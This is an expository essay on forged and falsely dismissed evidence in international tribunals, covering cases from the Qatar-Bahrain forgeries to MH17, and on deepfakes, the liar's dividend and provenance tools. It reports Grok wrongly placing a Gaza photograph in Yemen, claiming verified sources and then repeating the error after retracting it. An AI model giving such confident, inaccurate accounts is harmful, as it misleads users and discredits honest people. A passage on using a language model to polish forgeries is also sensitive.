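In March 1998 the court ordered Qatar to report on the authenticity of each challenged document. Qatar explained in its *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) that it had few historical records of its own and had begun collecting them. It had acquired the 82 documents from 15 sellers and donors between 1989 and 1993. If the seal manufacturer's dates are right, someone put the modern seals on eight of them during roughly the same period. That would fit a forger supplying an eager buyer, but it doesn't show who the forger was or that Qatar knew about the forgery.

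In the early 1990s, Qatar had sent a sample of its collection to Walter Koch, a German forensic expert, who tested whether the paper and ink were compatible with the documents' dates. He found nothing to raise doubts. His certificates cover six of the documents that Qatar later filed, and at least two of those six are on Bahrain's list of documents with the 1956 royal arms. Koch had checked the age of the materials, and such a test could miss a forgery written on old paper. Someone who knew heraldry could have caught the error by looking at the arms.

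After Bahrain's challenge, Qatar hired four more teams, and they did not agree.

| Qatar's experts | What they examined | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Tarawneh and Irshaid, forensic examiners | 75 originals | All authentic, in the handwriting of 57 people |
| Crown and Carney, forensic examiners | 75 originals and four photocopies | 77 of the 79 had faults or flaws |
| Ilhan and Kursun, Ottoman historians | 27 Ottoman documents | Not official documents, but possibly drafts, copies or translations |
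| A boundaries research unit at Durham University | Whether the contents fitted known history | Most did, and only one caused a problem |

The Durham finding is only limited evidence that the documents were authentic. Qatar had asked its historians whether the contents were consistent with known facts, not whether the documents were authentic, and a forger who knows some history can write a letter that is consistent with it.

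Qatar also suggested that dealers might have added wrong seals to genuine letters to raise the price. This could explain some of the modern seals, but not the letters to dead people or the letter by a ten-year-old. The report by Crown and Carney is probably the best evidence against the documents, because they were working for Qatar, which wanted the documents to be genuine. Qatar thought their findings might have been too categorical, but it announced that it would disregard all 82 documents because the experts disagreed.

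### An agreement instead of a finding

In December 1998, Qatar expressed regret to the International Court of Justice and Bahrain for the situation and the inconvenience. In February 1999, it wrote that it still could not accept the word "forged". The court never decided whether the documents were forged. Its order of 17 February in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1999) recorded Qatar's decision to disregard the documents, barred both sides from relying on them in their next written arguments, and gave the two states two more months to write those arguments.

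Qatar kept its claim to the islands but based it on different grounds, mainly original title and the islands' closeness to its coast. In 2001 the court awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain, and Zubarah, a disputed area on the mainland, to Qatar. In its judgment, the court described the exchange of letters about the documents without criticising anyone.

One judge, Yves Fortier, whom Bahrain had appointed to the bench for this case, thought the court had a duty to do more than narrate what had happened. He argued in Fortier (2001), *Separate Opinion of Judge Fortier*, that the documents had "polluted" Qatar's whole case, and noted that some of them had resurfaced, directly or indirectly, in Qatar's later arguments.

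The legal scholar Cecily Rose (2017), in *Fraudulent Evidence at the International Court of Justice*, also thinks the court was too passive. It could have required both sides to submit reports on the challenged documents before accepting more written arguments, appointed its own experts, and then ruled on authenticity. Bahrain had offered to pay for an expert commission.

The court's approach kept the documents out of the final judgment without a long hearing on their authenticity. But it left the forger unidentified and gave other states little reason to check their evidence more carefully. It also worked only because Bahrain objected. Rose points out that the court has no duty to investigate suspicious evidence that nobody challenges, and appears never to have investigated whether a document was authentic. An opponent may prefer to keep quiet, because a challenge could draw attention to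 doubtful documents in its own files.

Bahrain complained of "huge expense" but gave no figure. It sent 16 expert reports and witness statements with its first letter. Almost two and a half years passed between Qatar's memorial and the court's order.

The documents remained in circulation after being disregarded in one case. In *The Forensic Document Examinations in the Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation*, Tytell (2006) told other examiners that the documents were part of a larger group of fakes, of unknown size, and that more could turn up in future disputes.

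### The Soviet report on Katyn

In April 1943, German forces announced they had found a mass grave of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in Russia. Germany said the Soviet Union had shot the men in 1940, while the Soviet Union said Germany had shot them in 1941. The date was crucial because the Soviet Union controlled the forest until the Germans took the area in July 1941.

The Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot the prisoners in April and May 1940, after Stalin and other leaders signed an order. After the Germans retreated, a Soviet commission investigated and falsely reported in January 1944 that the killings had followed the German invasion. Its members included the medical academician Nikolai Burdenko, the writer Alexei Tolstoy and a senior clergyman.

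Schabas (2015), in *The Katyn Forest Massacre and the Nuremberg Trial*, recounts how Soviet prosecutors used this report against Nazi leaders. They insisted on including Katyn in the indictment, although the American and British prosecutors objected. They first put the number of victims at 925, then delayed filing the indictment to change it to 11,000. In February 1946 they submitted the commission's report as exhibit USSR-54.

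Article 21 of the tribunal's charter required the judges to take notice of official reports from Allied war-crimes committees, so prosecutors did not have to prove the contents in the usual way. According to an introduction to the report by the Soviet Special Commission (1944), the exhibits included 31 such Soviet reports.

The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, went further and argued that the defence could not contest an official government act at all. The other judges rejected this and let Hermann Göring's lawyer, Otto Stahmer, call witnesses, which limited the damage that Article 21 could do. There may be good reasons to accept an official report without calling everyone who worked on it, but Nikitchenko's interpretation would have prevented the defendants from showing that the report was false.

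On 1 and 2 July 1946, the judges heard three witnesses from each side. The Soviet report had blamed a German officer it called "Arnes". The real officer, Friedrich Ahrens, testified that he had taken up his post at Katyn in the second half of November 1941, but the indictment dated the killings to September. The report had named the wrong person for the post at that date, as some of the Qatari documents had also done.

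In 1943 a British ambassador had also pointed out that the bodies wore winter clothing, which did not suit killings in late summer. Ahrens said that the German pathologist had shown him a diary that ended in the spring of 1940. The judges had reason to be careful with this evidence, since it was second-hand and the Soviet Union was accusing Ahrens of murder. A British official noticed that the Soviet investigation, even if genuine, proved only that some of the Poles had died after March 1940.

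The tribunal's judgment did not mention Katyn. The tribunal had jurisdiction only over the European Axis, so it could not have convicted Soviet officials. A US House committee blamed the NKVD in 1952, but the Soviet Union did not admit responsibility until April 1990, when President Mikhail Gorbachev also gave Poland lists of the prisoners.

The false charge took up two days of the trial and left the victims' families without an official admission for another 44 years. It also gave Robert Faurisson, a French Holocaust denier, an argument for doubting the rest of the Nuremberg record. Schabas answers that the tribunal never held the Nazi leaders responsible for Katyn, and that leaving out the charge should make its judgment more credible. This is a good answer, but Faurisson could still point out, correctly, that an Allied government had submitted a false official report.

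The report was so difficult to expose because the Soviet Union, a suspect in the massacre, controlled the site, wrote the report, and supplied a prosecutor and a judge. The report carried distinguished names, but these could not replace an independent investigation.

### Witness L

False testimony may leave no document to examine. In August and September 1996, the prosecution called a young man, under the name Witness L, to testify against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY). He said he had been a guard at the Trnopolje camp and had committed murder and rape together with Tadić.

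The tribunal's flexible rules on evidence let the witness testify. The judges had also ordered protective measures that kept his identity secret, which made it less likely that someone who knew him would come forward and contradict him.

Witness "L" had told the court that his father was dead, and his family exposed him. According to *False Witness 'L' Goes Back To Sarajevo*, an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, the defence found the family, by accident, it claimed, and brought his father and brother to The Hague. At first he said that he did not know them, and they then spent half an hour alone with him.

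On 25 October 1996 the prosecution told the judges that the witness, whose real name was Dragan Opačić, had lied, and that it no longer relied on his testimony. According to the prosecutor's statement, in ICTY's *Tadic case* (1996), Opačić accused the Bosnian authorities of instigating the fabrication. The prosecutor opened an inquiry into the accusation, which needed support from someone else because Opačić had just admitted lying.

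The judges withdrew his protection and ordered the prosecution to investigate him for false testimony. The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to a second press release, also headed *Tadic case* (1996).

According to an ICTY summary of the Tadić verdict, Witness L's testimony had been the only support for most of the allegations about Trnopolje. The judges still convicted Tadić of other crimes, including beatings at the Omarska camp and the killing of two policemen, because those charges did not rest on Witness L's testimony.

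The prosecutor said the exposure vindicated the tribunal's procedures. This was partly fair, since her office investigated once the defence raised doubts and then told the judges promptly. But the prosecution had called the witness without discovering that his father was alive, and the defence found the family only by luck.

### Russian images and flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry presented journalists with satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian Buk missile launchers in the area.

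The ministry could publish the images without satisfying any court's rules. When the case reached court, the judges had wide freedom in weighing the evidence. Dutch criminal judges largely assess the reliability of evidence for themselves, and the European Court of Human Rights has no fixed rules excluding particular kinds of evidence.

Bellingcat's open-source investigators compared the Russian images with dated commercial satellite pictures of the same places. They concluded from vegetation and other marks on the ground that the images were older than Russia claimed. Image analysts criticised Bellingcat's separate analysis of compression patterns in the files. The satellite comparison did not depend on that method, and anyone with access to the commercial pictures could repeat it.

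A Russian arms manufacturer, Almaz-Antey, argued that the missile that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 had come from near the village of Zaroshchenske. In November 2022 the Hague District Court rejected this claim and found that the missile had come from farmland near Pervomaiskyi, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the attack.

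The judges could reject Russia's account of the launch without finding out who had prepared each satellite image, because they had several independent sources, including intercepted calls, photographs and videos, that pointed to a different launch site. This approach was slow, and the victims' families waited more than eight years for the Dutch verdict. Nobody seems to have stood trial for the images.

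### Which of these clues would AI remove?

A forger with today's tools would leave some of the same clues and avoid others.

| What exposed the older evidence | Would it expose an AI forgery? |
|---|---|
| Shared paper and modern seals | Not if the forger supplies only a digital file |
| Dead correspondents and an office that never existed | Often, but a careful forger can check for these |
| No trace in other archives | Yes, if the archives are searchable and the forger has not planted copies |
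| A father who was still alive | Yes, because AI can invent a family history but not change the real one |
| Dated satellite pictures of the same place | Yes, if the investigator gets them from the company that holds them |

A language model could easily make a mistake like "Vali of Hasa". If many of the British records in its training text used the wrong title, the model might repeat it in a letter supposedly written by an Ottoman official. It could also invent a rank or put an officer in the wrong brigade, just as it invents paragraph numbers. Historians and former colleagues would still help catch such errors.

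But a forger can also use a model to remove errors in dates. He could ask it to list everyone named in the letters, find out when each person was born, died and held office, and correct any dates that don't fit. It would miss some errors, especially about obscure people, but it would probably have caught a letter dated after the death of the famous official who supposedly wrote it.

A small improvement in a forger's accuracy can make a collection of forgeries much harder to expose. If each document has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that an expert would notice, and the mistakes are independent, a collection of 81 documents has a 98% chance of containing at least one such mistake. If the forger cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the chance falls to about 33%.

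A forger who makes more documents is more likely to make a mistake, but one mistake discredits the whole collection only if something links the documents. The Qatari documents shared seals and sheets of paper, and they came from a single archive. AI-generated files can reach an investigator through dozens of unrelated accounts, each with its own style and layout.

The time needed to investigate forgeries may be the greater problem. Bahrain took almost a year to investigate 81 documents, or more than four days each. At that rate, 8,100 documents would take about a century. A forger with a language model could quickly produce that many, with names and dates that agree across all of them, whereas the 1990s forger had to find old paper and write each page by hand.

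AI can also help the people who check documents by translating Ottoman Turkish, comparing thousands of seals, and looking for officers recorded in two places on the same day. But it cannot search boxes that nobody has catalogued or scanned, or examine the ink on a letter from a scan.

Asking for the original is therefore still a good test of a document that supposedly began on paper. A forger who has only a digital file must either explain why the original is missing or make a physical document and risk choosing the wrong paper, ink or seal. The test is less useful for an order that an officer typed on a phone, because a genuine one would have no paper original either.

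In the hospital case, suppose an anonymous source sends the prosecutor scans of 81 orders from the brigade that may have fired the missile. One of them names the hospital as a target. An analyst could first check who commanded the brigade on the date of each order, and whether the officer who supposedly signed the hospital order was alive and in that post at the time. She could then look for traces of the order at the missile battery, since it should have left some there as well as at headquarters.

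She could also ask a former officer to review the orders, mixed with some she knows are genuine, without telling him which ones she doubts. If he finds an order signed by a man who had died a month earlier, she should check what else connects it to the rest of the batch. Even if he finds nothing wrong, the 81 orders came from one anonymous source, so they can't corroborate one another.

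## Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Forgeries also help people discredit a genuine document or video without having to show that it is fake. In February 2017, Amnesty International reported mass hangings at Saydnaya, a Syrian military prison. President Bashar al-Assad tried to discredit the report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they argued that it becomes easier to deny a real recording as the public learns what AI can do. A campaign that teaches people about deepfakes may therefore also help liars.

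Impostor bias is a general tendency to doubt images, audio and video and to assume that AI made them. Casu and colleagues proposed the term in a 2024 paper on digital forensics. The bias can lead people to reject a genuine video even when nobody has falsely claimed that it is fake.

People can discount genuine evidence in at least three ways. In the hospital case, the commander could claim that a genuine clip of the strike is fake. Newspaper readers could stop believing any footage from the war, including the clip. Or an investigator could leave the clip out of her file because she cannot rule out that AI generated it.

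### Politicians who call true stories fake

The best experiments on false denials concern American politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each person saw a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read the story and others watched a clip of about ten seconds.

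The researchers then showed some participants a made-up reply from the politician. In one version he said that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another he blamed his opponents and called on supporters to support him. A control group saw no reply. Everyone then answered questions such as whether they would vote for the politician or defend him against critics.

The table shows how much each reply raised support in the two experiments that used both text and video. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect in this kind of research and 0.2 a medium one.

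| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read a story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. The denials worked even on supporters of the other party. They worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a simple denial that did not mention misinformation.

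The difference between text and video is partly reassuring, since it suggests that people still tend to believe what they see. But the comparison was not perfectly fair, because the politician in the video condition had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, a bolder claim than calling a written story false and misleading.

Video may also be losing its advantage. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and one of the two replies began to work against video. Schiff and colleagues could not say whether greater awareness was the reason, because the second experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. In a more recent experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found that politicians may gain by calling genuine audiovisual evidence fake (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual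 Material*, 2026).

War-crimes reports are largely text, and the Amnesty report that Assad dismissed relied heavily on interviews with former prisoners and guards. If the American results apply to such reports, a written account of the nurse's testimony would be easier to deny than the video of the strike, even though most warnings about AI concern video.

The denials did not consistently make people disbelieve the story. Four of the experiments showed no clear effect on belief or were inconclusive. The fifth used a more precise question, whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to about 35%. Some people may want an excuse to stay loyal. A commander could likewise keep his supporters without convincing them that the hospital video is fake.

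A correction can help. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, notes that fact-checking eliminated the gain in one experiment.

### The European Court and the soldier's photograph

Russia made a similar denial at the European Court of Human Rights in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, this time about the profile picture of Stanislav Tarasov, a Russian soldier whom investigators had placed at a site of artillery attacks in 2014.

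Russia's one good point was that two versions of the photograph existed and only one showed a number on a tank. Its other arguments were weaker. According to Just Security, Russia said that a slight halo around the soldier "may indicate montage" and that someone might have copied a single vehicle to make the whole column of tanks behind him.

In November 2022, the court noted that Tarasov had posted the edited version himself. On the other points, Russia had pointed only to signs of "potential" fakery. The judges held that this "falls quite significantly short of establishing that the photograph has been fabricated".

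This seems the right way to handle such claims. The side relying on the photograph had an answer to the specific discrepancy, which deserved one, but a list of things that might have happened deserves less effort because someone could write such a list about any photograph. Russia was also best placed to ask its own soldier about his picture.

The ruling offers less protection to an anonymous clip. Investigators could explain the edited photograph because they knew whose account it came from and could compare the versions. If two versions of the hospital clip turned up on anonymous accounts, one with a military truck outside the entrance and one without, it might be impossible to tell which came first. The commander's lawyers would then have a reasonable objection, even if one clip was genuine.

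### What lawyers dispute in national trials

Objections that genuine evidence is fake seem to be uncommon in war-crimes trials. As McDermott and colleagues report, Anne Hausknecht found that lawyers in national trials dispute the relevance of user-generated evidence much more often than its authenticity.

One likely reason is where the evidence comes from. In several recent trials, prosecutors used photographs and videos from seized phones and USB devices. A man whose phone contains a picture of him standing beside a body will struggle to call it a deepfake, so his lawyer may do better to accept the picture as genuine and argue that he arrived after the killing.

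A lawyer who calls a video fake without evidence also risks losing the judges' trust. In *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht list a few unsuccessful attempts to use the liar's dividend in other kinds of cases. Lawyers for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, suggested that evidence against him might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted him. In a lawsuit over a Tesla car, the company's side suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might be a deepfake.

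Jenkins and colleagues, apparently writing in early 2025, had not yet seen the tactic in accountability proceedings for mass atrocities. Just Security treats the Tarasov photograph as an exception, but Russia mostly alleged conventional editing. Both sources could be right if they differ on whether a claim of fakery has to involve AI to count.

These findings come from cases that reached court. If a prosecutor drops a genuine video because she expects a challenge to its authenticity, no judgment will mention it. Case law therefore probably understates the problem, though nobody seems to know by how much.

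### Mock jurors and an airstrike in Yemen

TRUE, a research project at Swansea University, studied how ordinary people judge this kind of evidence. In September 2023 it staged a fictional trial in London with real barristers, and later showed a recording of it to mock jurors. Researchers then transcribed and analysed what the jurors said to each other.

The fictional defendant was a Saudi air force pilot accused of bombing civilians in Sana'a, the Yemeni capital, on 7 May 2018. According to 9BR Chambers' *Joshua Kern and Kirsty Sutherland appear as counsel in landmark mock trial*, the prosecution said he struck a street and then returned to bomb the rescuers. The defence said he carried out a single strike, on a presidential palace elsewhere, with no civilians present. The prosecution relied on a real video from Twitter that appeared to show the second bomb landing. A Bellingcat analyst who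 had verified the video testified as an expert.

The mock jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. Jenkins and colleagues report, without giving figures, that deepfakes were not central to the jurors' discussions. The jurors spent more time on whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some also hesitated to rely on the video because the person who filmed it could not testify.

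This does not show that jurors are immune to claims of fakery. The defence had urged the jury to be wary of a video whose maker nobody could identify, and the jurors worried about that. They might have talked much more about deepfakes if a barrister had spent an hour on the subject. The trial also took place in 2023, when realistic synthetic video was much harder to make.

### Do these results apply to judges?

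Professional judges seem to have similar concerns to the mock jurors. *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* (McDermott Rees and Hausknecht, 2026) compared the mock trial with interviews with international judges. Both groups wanted corroboration, cared about who had made a video and whether that person was biased, and considered expert testimony crucial.

The experiments on voters are a much weaker guide to what judges would do. Participants saw a ten-second clip or a short text, then one reply that nobody rebutted. At a trial, the prosecutor can rebut a denial with experts and other footage, which resembles the fact-check that eliminated the politicians' gain. Judges must also give reasons for their decisions, and they aren't deciding whether to vote for the accused.

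But professional training may not remove impostor bias. The ICC judges who said in interviews that an unsupported claim of fakery would not persuade them were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. An experiment would be better evidence. According to UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?*, the TRUE project includes studies of legal professionals and laypeople.

Voters also affect war-crimes trials more directly, because the ICC has no police force and relies on governments to arrest suspects. If a commander persuades his own public that video evidence against him is fake, his government will find it easier to refuse to hand him over, and the judges may never see the video.

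### People who doubt real footage without a liar

Researchers at University College Cork studied tweets about deepfakes in the war in Ukraine and concluded that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos, Echo Live reported in *Irish study finds ‘deepfakes’ from Ukraine war undermining trust in conflict footage*.

Experiments suggest how people could come to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *Looks real, feels fake*, 128 Americans watched short interviews with famous actors, some genuine and some deepfakes. When researchers asked outright whether a video was authentic, participants became better at recognising deepfakes but worse at recognising real videos. The question may simply have made them more likely to answer "fake".

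People also find oddities in genuine videos. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study of clips of the actor Tom Cruise, in which 34% of those who saw only real clips reported something unusual, about the same share as in a group that saw a deepfake. An odd shadow or stiff expression noticed by an untrained viewer is therefore poor evidence that a video is fake.

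Jenkins and colleagues found that telling people how well they had done at spotting deepfakes did not make them more accurate, but made them more likely to suspect the videos they saw next. Training can therefore increase the risk that genuine videos are rejected. Anyone who trains investigators or judges should test them on genuine videos as well as fakes, and count a rejected genuine video as a mistake.

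After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's government published a photograph of a burned body, which it said was a baby's. A free online detector labelled the picture AI-generated, and people shared that result as proof that Israel had faked it. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, found no sign that AI had made the picture, as 404 Media reported in *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors of War* (2023).

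### A girl in Gaza whom Grok placed in Yemen

Chatbots can discredit a genuine photograph by giving it the wrong place and date. On 2 August 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, took a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When social media users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, where the picture came from, Grok misidentified it as a picture of Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old girl in Yemen, from October 2018.

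AFP reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025) that when a user challenged the answer, Grok said it relied on verified sources. It later said the answer was wrong, then repeated it the next day. Critics accused Aymeric Caron, a French MP who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also said the picture was from Yemen.

Amal Hussain was a real child whose photograph had become one of the best-known images of the famine in Yemen, which probably explains the error. A chatbot trained on many captions about a starving girl in Yemen may produce one of them for a similar picture, much as a language model fills in a plausible paragraph number for a judgment that rarely appears in its training data.

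An investigator who received Grok's answer could check it in a few steps:

1. **Look for an older copy.** If the picture dates from 2018, someone should be able to produce a copy published before August 2025. A reverse image search that finds only newer copies does not prove the date, but Grok's claim would still have nothing to support it.
2. **Find the photograph that Grok described.** Newspapers published pictures of Amal Hussain in 2018. Putting them beside the Gaza picture shows two different girls.
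3. **Ask the agency.** AFP knows who took the picture and when, and should have the original file and other frames from the same visit.
4. **Ask the people in it.** The girl's mother could confirm when and where al-Qattaa photographed them, if someone can reach her safely.

Asking Grok again would not help, because its second answer would be no more reliable than its first. Asking another chatbot would be only slightly better. Le Chat agreed with Grok, but both systems had probably learned from many of the same captions about Yemen, so their agreement was weak corroboration.

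Caron was accused of putting a new caption on old footage. This is a common problem, so the chatbot's answer was easy to believe. A false correction can make an honest person seem deceptive. The ICRC similarly fears that people who cannot find an invented file will suspect the organization of hiding it.

The picture came from a major news agency, which could defend it within days. A photograph from a villager's phone would have no agency to defend it. If a chatbot misattributed it to another war, the villager might never find out, and an investigator who trusted the answer might delete the photograph as a copy of an older one.

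### When investigators ask for too much

Investigators can also lose genuine evidence by setting too strict a standard. Suppose an office receives 1,000 genuine clips and 50 fakes, and the invented figures from the earlier example of a judge assessing a clip apply. If the office accepts every clip that matches the right street, it will keep 950 genuine clips and 45 fakes. If it instead requires a second recording of the same event, it will probably keep at most one fake, but only 400 genuine clips.

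The stricter rule makes sense if the clip will be the main proof of a murder, but much less sense for deciding which clips to investigate further, because the office would discard another 550 genuine clips to avoid about 45 fakes.

A fixed requirement for several recordings would make secret crimes harder to prove and favour victims in richer places. A bombing in a city centre may have dozens of witnesses with phones, but torture in a cell is rarely filmed by more than one camera. One ICC judge contrasted Ukraine, where people record the war every day, with Sudan, where far fewer have smartphones or electricity.

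Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, argue that early efforts to professionalize digital evidence practices aimed at the legal standards of international bodies, and so began to pull the work away from the local communities that had recorded the evidence. Just Security warns of a related injustice, in which documenters must painstakingly prove that every video is authentic while the accused can simply call it fake.

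Livingston (2025), in *Deepfakes in the Courtroom*, expects deepfakes to raise the cost of litigation because parties will need forensic specialists even for legitimate evidence. A government can afford specialists more easily than a village association can, so it has a reason to dispute every piece of evidence, even if it expects to lose most of the disputes.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, says in *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024) that easier dismissal of real content is a larger threat than false content that people believe. It warns that general mistrust could "poison the well" for all audiovisual evidence in court. The court cases so far do not show this happening, but the experiments on viewers suggest the worry is reasonable.

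Investigators can avoid some of the loss by keeping "unverified" separate from "false". In the hospital case, suppose the investigator finds the clip on the first day, before she knows about the shop's security camera. She can't confirm who filmed it and has no second recording. If she labels it "probably AI" and deletes it, she will have nothing to compare with the shop's footage when that turns up a month later. If she labels it "unverified: no second recording, filmer unknown" and keeps the file, a colleague can compare the smoke in the two videos and change the label.

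The commander may still say the clip is fake. The prosecutor can then ask his lawyers which part they think is false and why. If they point to the missing metadata, she can explain that X removes it and show them the shop's recording. If they have found a picture from a year earlier that shows the same street with the same parked cars, she should investigate, because the clip could be synthetic.

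## What provenance records and deepfake detectors can establish

The commander's lawyers would have less to dispute if the man across the street had filmed the strike with an app that recorded the time and place. Such apps create provenance records, which show where an item came from and who made it. A deepfake detector examines only the pictures or sound and estimates whether AI made them.

### Hashes, timestamps and signatures

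A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns any file, however large, into 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Changing one pixel in a video changes its hash just as thoroughly, so anyone who kept the old hash can calculate a new one and compare the two to see whether the file is still the same.

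A matching hash doesn't show that a video is genuine, because a synthetic video has a hash too. WITNESS's *Making Your Metadata Matter Part 2* (2020) points out that what a hash proves also depends on when someone calculated it. If an investigator downloads the hospital clip on Tuesday and hashes it on Thursday, the hash cannot rule out a change on Wednesday.

Hash methods also become unsafe with age. Quick recalls that Flame, malware discovered in 2012, exploited a weakness in the older MD5 method to forge digital signatures. An office with an archive of MD5 hashes should add SHA-256 hashes while it still has good reason to trust the files.

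To create a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives the file's hash, adds the time and signs the result. This proves the file existed by then. The service doesn't need to see the video, which is useful if it shows a witness in hiding. But the timestamp doesn't prove when someone filmed the video, since anyone could get a timestamp today for a clip from 2014.

Timestamps are most useful when they are made soon after filming. Eyes On Ice, a newsletter about filming American immigration officers, describes a free app that splits a recording into 15-second pieces, uploads them to the user's own cloud storage, and gives each a hash and an independent timestamp. The fake Evin prison video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike. A timestamp from the first minute would leave a forger far less time to fabricate a video, unless the forger knew about the strike in advance.

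A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer uses a secret private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. To find out whose key it is, the checker relies on a certificate from an organisation that is supposed to have verified the holder's identity. Someone who steals the key can sign any file, and an honest signer can unknowingly sign a fake.

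### From a phone to a court

The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities, a free Android app, in 2015. Suppose the man across the street has it on his phone.

While a user films, the eyeWitness to Atrocities app records the time, the GPS position, the phone's movements, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. The app also calculates a hash. The video does not appear in the phone's regular gallery, so a soldier who searches the phone at a checkpoint is less likely to find it.

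He may not have an internet connection until the next day. When he does, the app uploads the video to a server run by LexisNexis, a legal information company. The system then hashes the file again and compares the result with the hash from the phone, according to the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness*. From then on, it logs who opens the file and when.

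An eyeWitness user can share a video only after uploading it, so eyeWitness always has a master copy to compare with later versions. The user also controls whether and how others may use the video. Volunteer lawyers catalogue the footage for investigators and courts.

When the prosecutor receives the clip, she can show that nobody has changed it since the phone recorded it, and she has good evidence of where the phone was. The commander's lawyers could still challenge what the clip shows, although the association's president praised evidence that "cannot be altered or challenged". Someone could have pointed the phone at a screen playing a synthetic video, and the hashes would still match.

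That trick would be much harder than posting a fake on X, though. The forger would have to take the screen to the right street at about the right time, or fake the GPS signal, cell towers and Wi-Fi networks all at once. A clip with these location and time records is therefore much better evidence than one from an anonymous account, but it doesn't identify who fired the missile.

### Content credentials and missing metadata

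C2PA is a standard for attaching signed provenance records, called content credentials, to pictures, videos and other files. A compatible camera adds a record, called a manifest, that contains a hash of the picture and statements about details such as the time and the device. If someone later crops the picture, compatible editing software can add a second manifest that describes the change. A viewer can then check the signatures and the picture's history.

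A manifest shows who signed which statements and whether the file has changed since, but the statements can still be false. The standard is also of little use when nobody attached a manifest or someone removed it.

Social media platforms usually strip metadata from uploads, so a missing manifest is not a sign of AI. Converting an upload into a new file also changes its hash, even though the scene looks the same, so a mismatch between the copy on X and the hash from the man's phone is not a sign of tampering. Quick notes that the archiving group Mnemonic saved and verified more than 500,000 videos in the eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that many had probably already lost their original metadata.

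Labels on AI output can also be removed. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025, but a forger can crop out a visible label, and reposting may remove the metadata.

Many people don't have a device that adds credentials. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, who contrasted people who have $9,000 C2PA cameras with those who have ordinary smartphones. She worries that courts will believe the smartphone users less often, even when their evidence is genuine. Some phones, including Google's Pixel 10, now sign photographs too, but few people who film attacks in Darfur are likely to own one.

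Pfefferkorn also thinks lawyers could encourage jurors to distrust any picture without credentials, which she calls the "reverse CSI effect". Rewald and colleagues use the same phrase for almost the opposite problem, in which people trust evidence too much because the technology behind it is sophisticated.

### What courts have done with these records

Courts have had few chances to assess such records. In September 2018, a court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity in the first case where a court admitted photographs and video from the eyeWitness app. The footage showed lawyers visiting a mass grave. *Mass atrocities?*, a JusticeInfo article, does not establish how far the footage contributed to the convictions, because the full written judgment was not yet available when it was published. The app's records could help prove where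 the grave was, but not who had killed the people in it.

Users had captured 100,000 items with the eyeWitness app by October 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. Four court cases in Ukraine have relied on its footage. Three were compensation claims for damaged buildings in Kharkiv, and the fourth was a tax dispute in which bombing had destroyed a company's financial records. A photograph with a reliable date and place suits these cases because the main question is whether a building had been damaged by a certain date. A war-crimes court also needs to know who attacked the building and why.

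The ICC has no rule that requires hashes. In the Ahmad Al Mahdi case, over the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu, its judges accepted open-source material without forensic certification because other evidence strongly supported it. Al Mahdi had also pleaded guilty, so the case is a poor guide to a contested trial. *Evidence of Atrocity Crimes* (2024) called it an open question whether the court would admit digital evidence from Ukraine and how much weight that evidence would carry.

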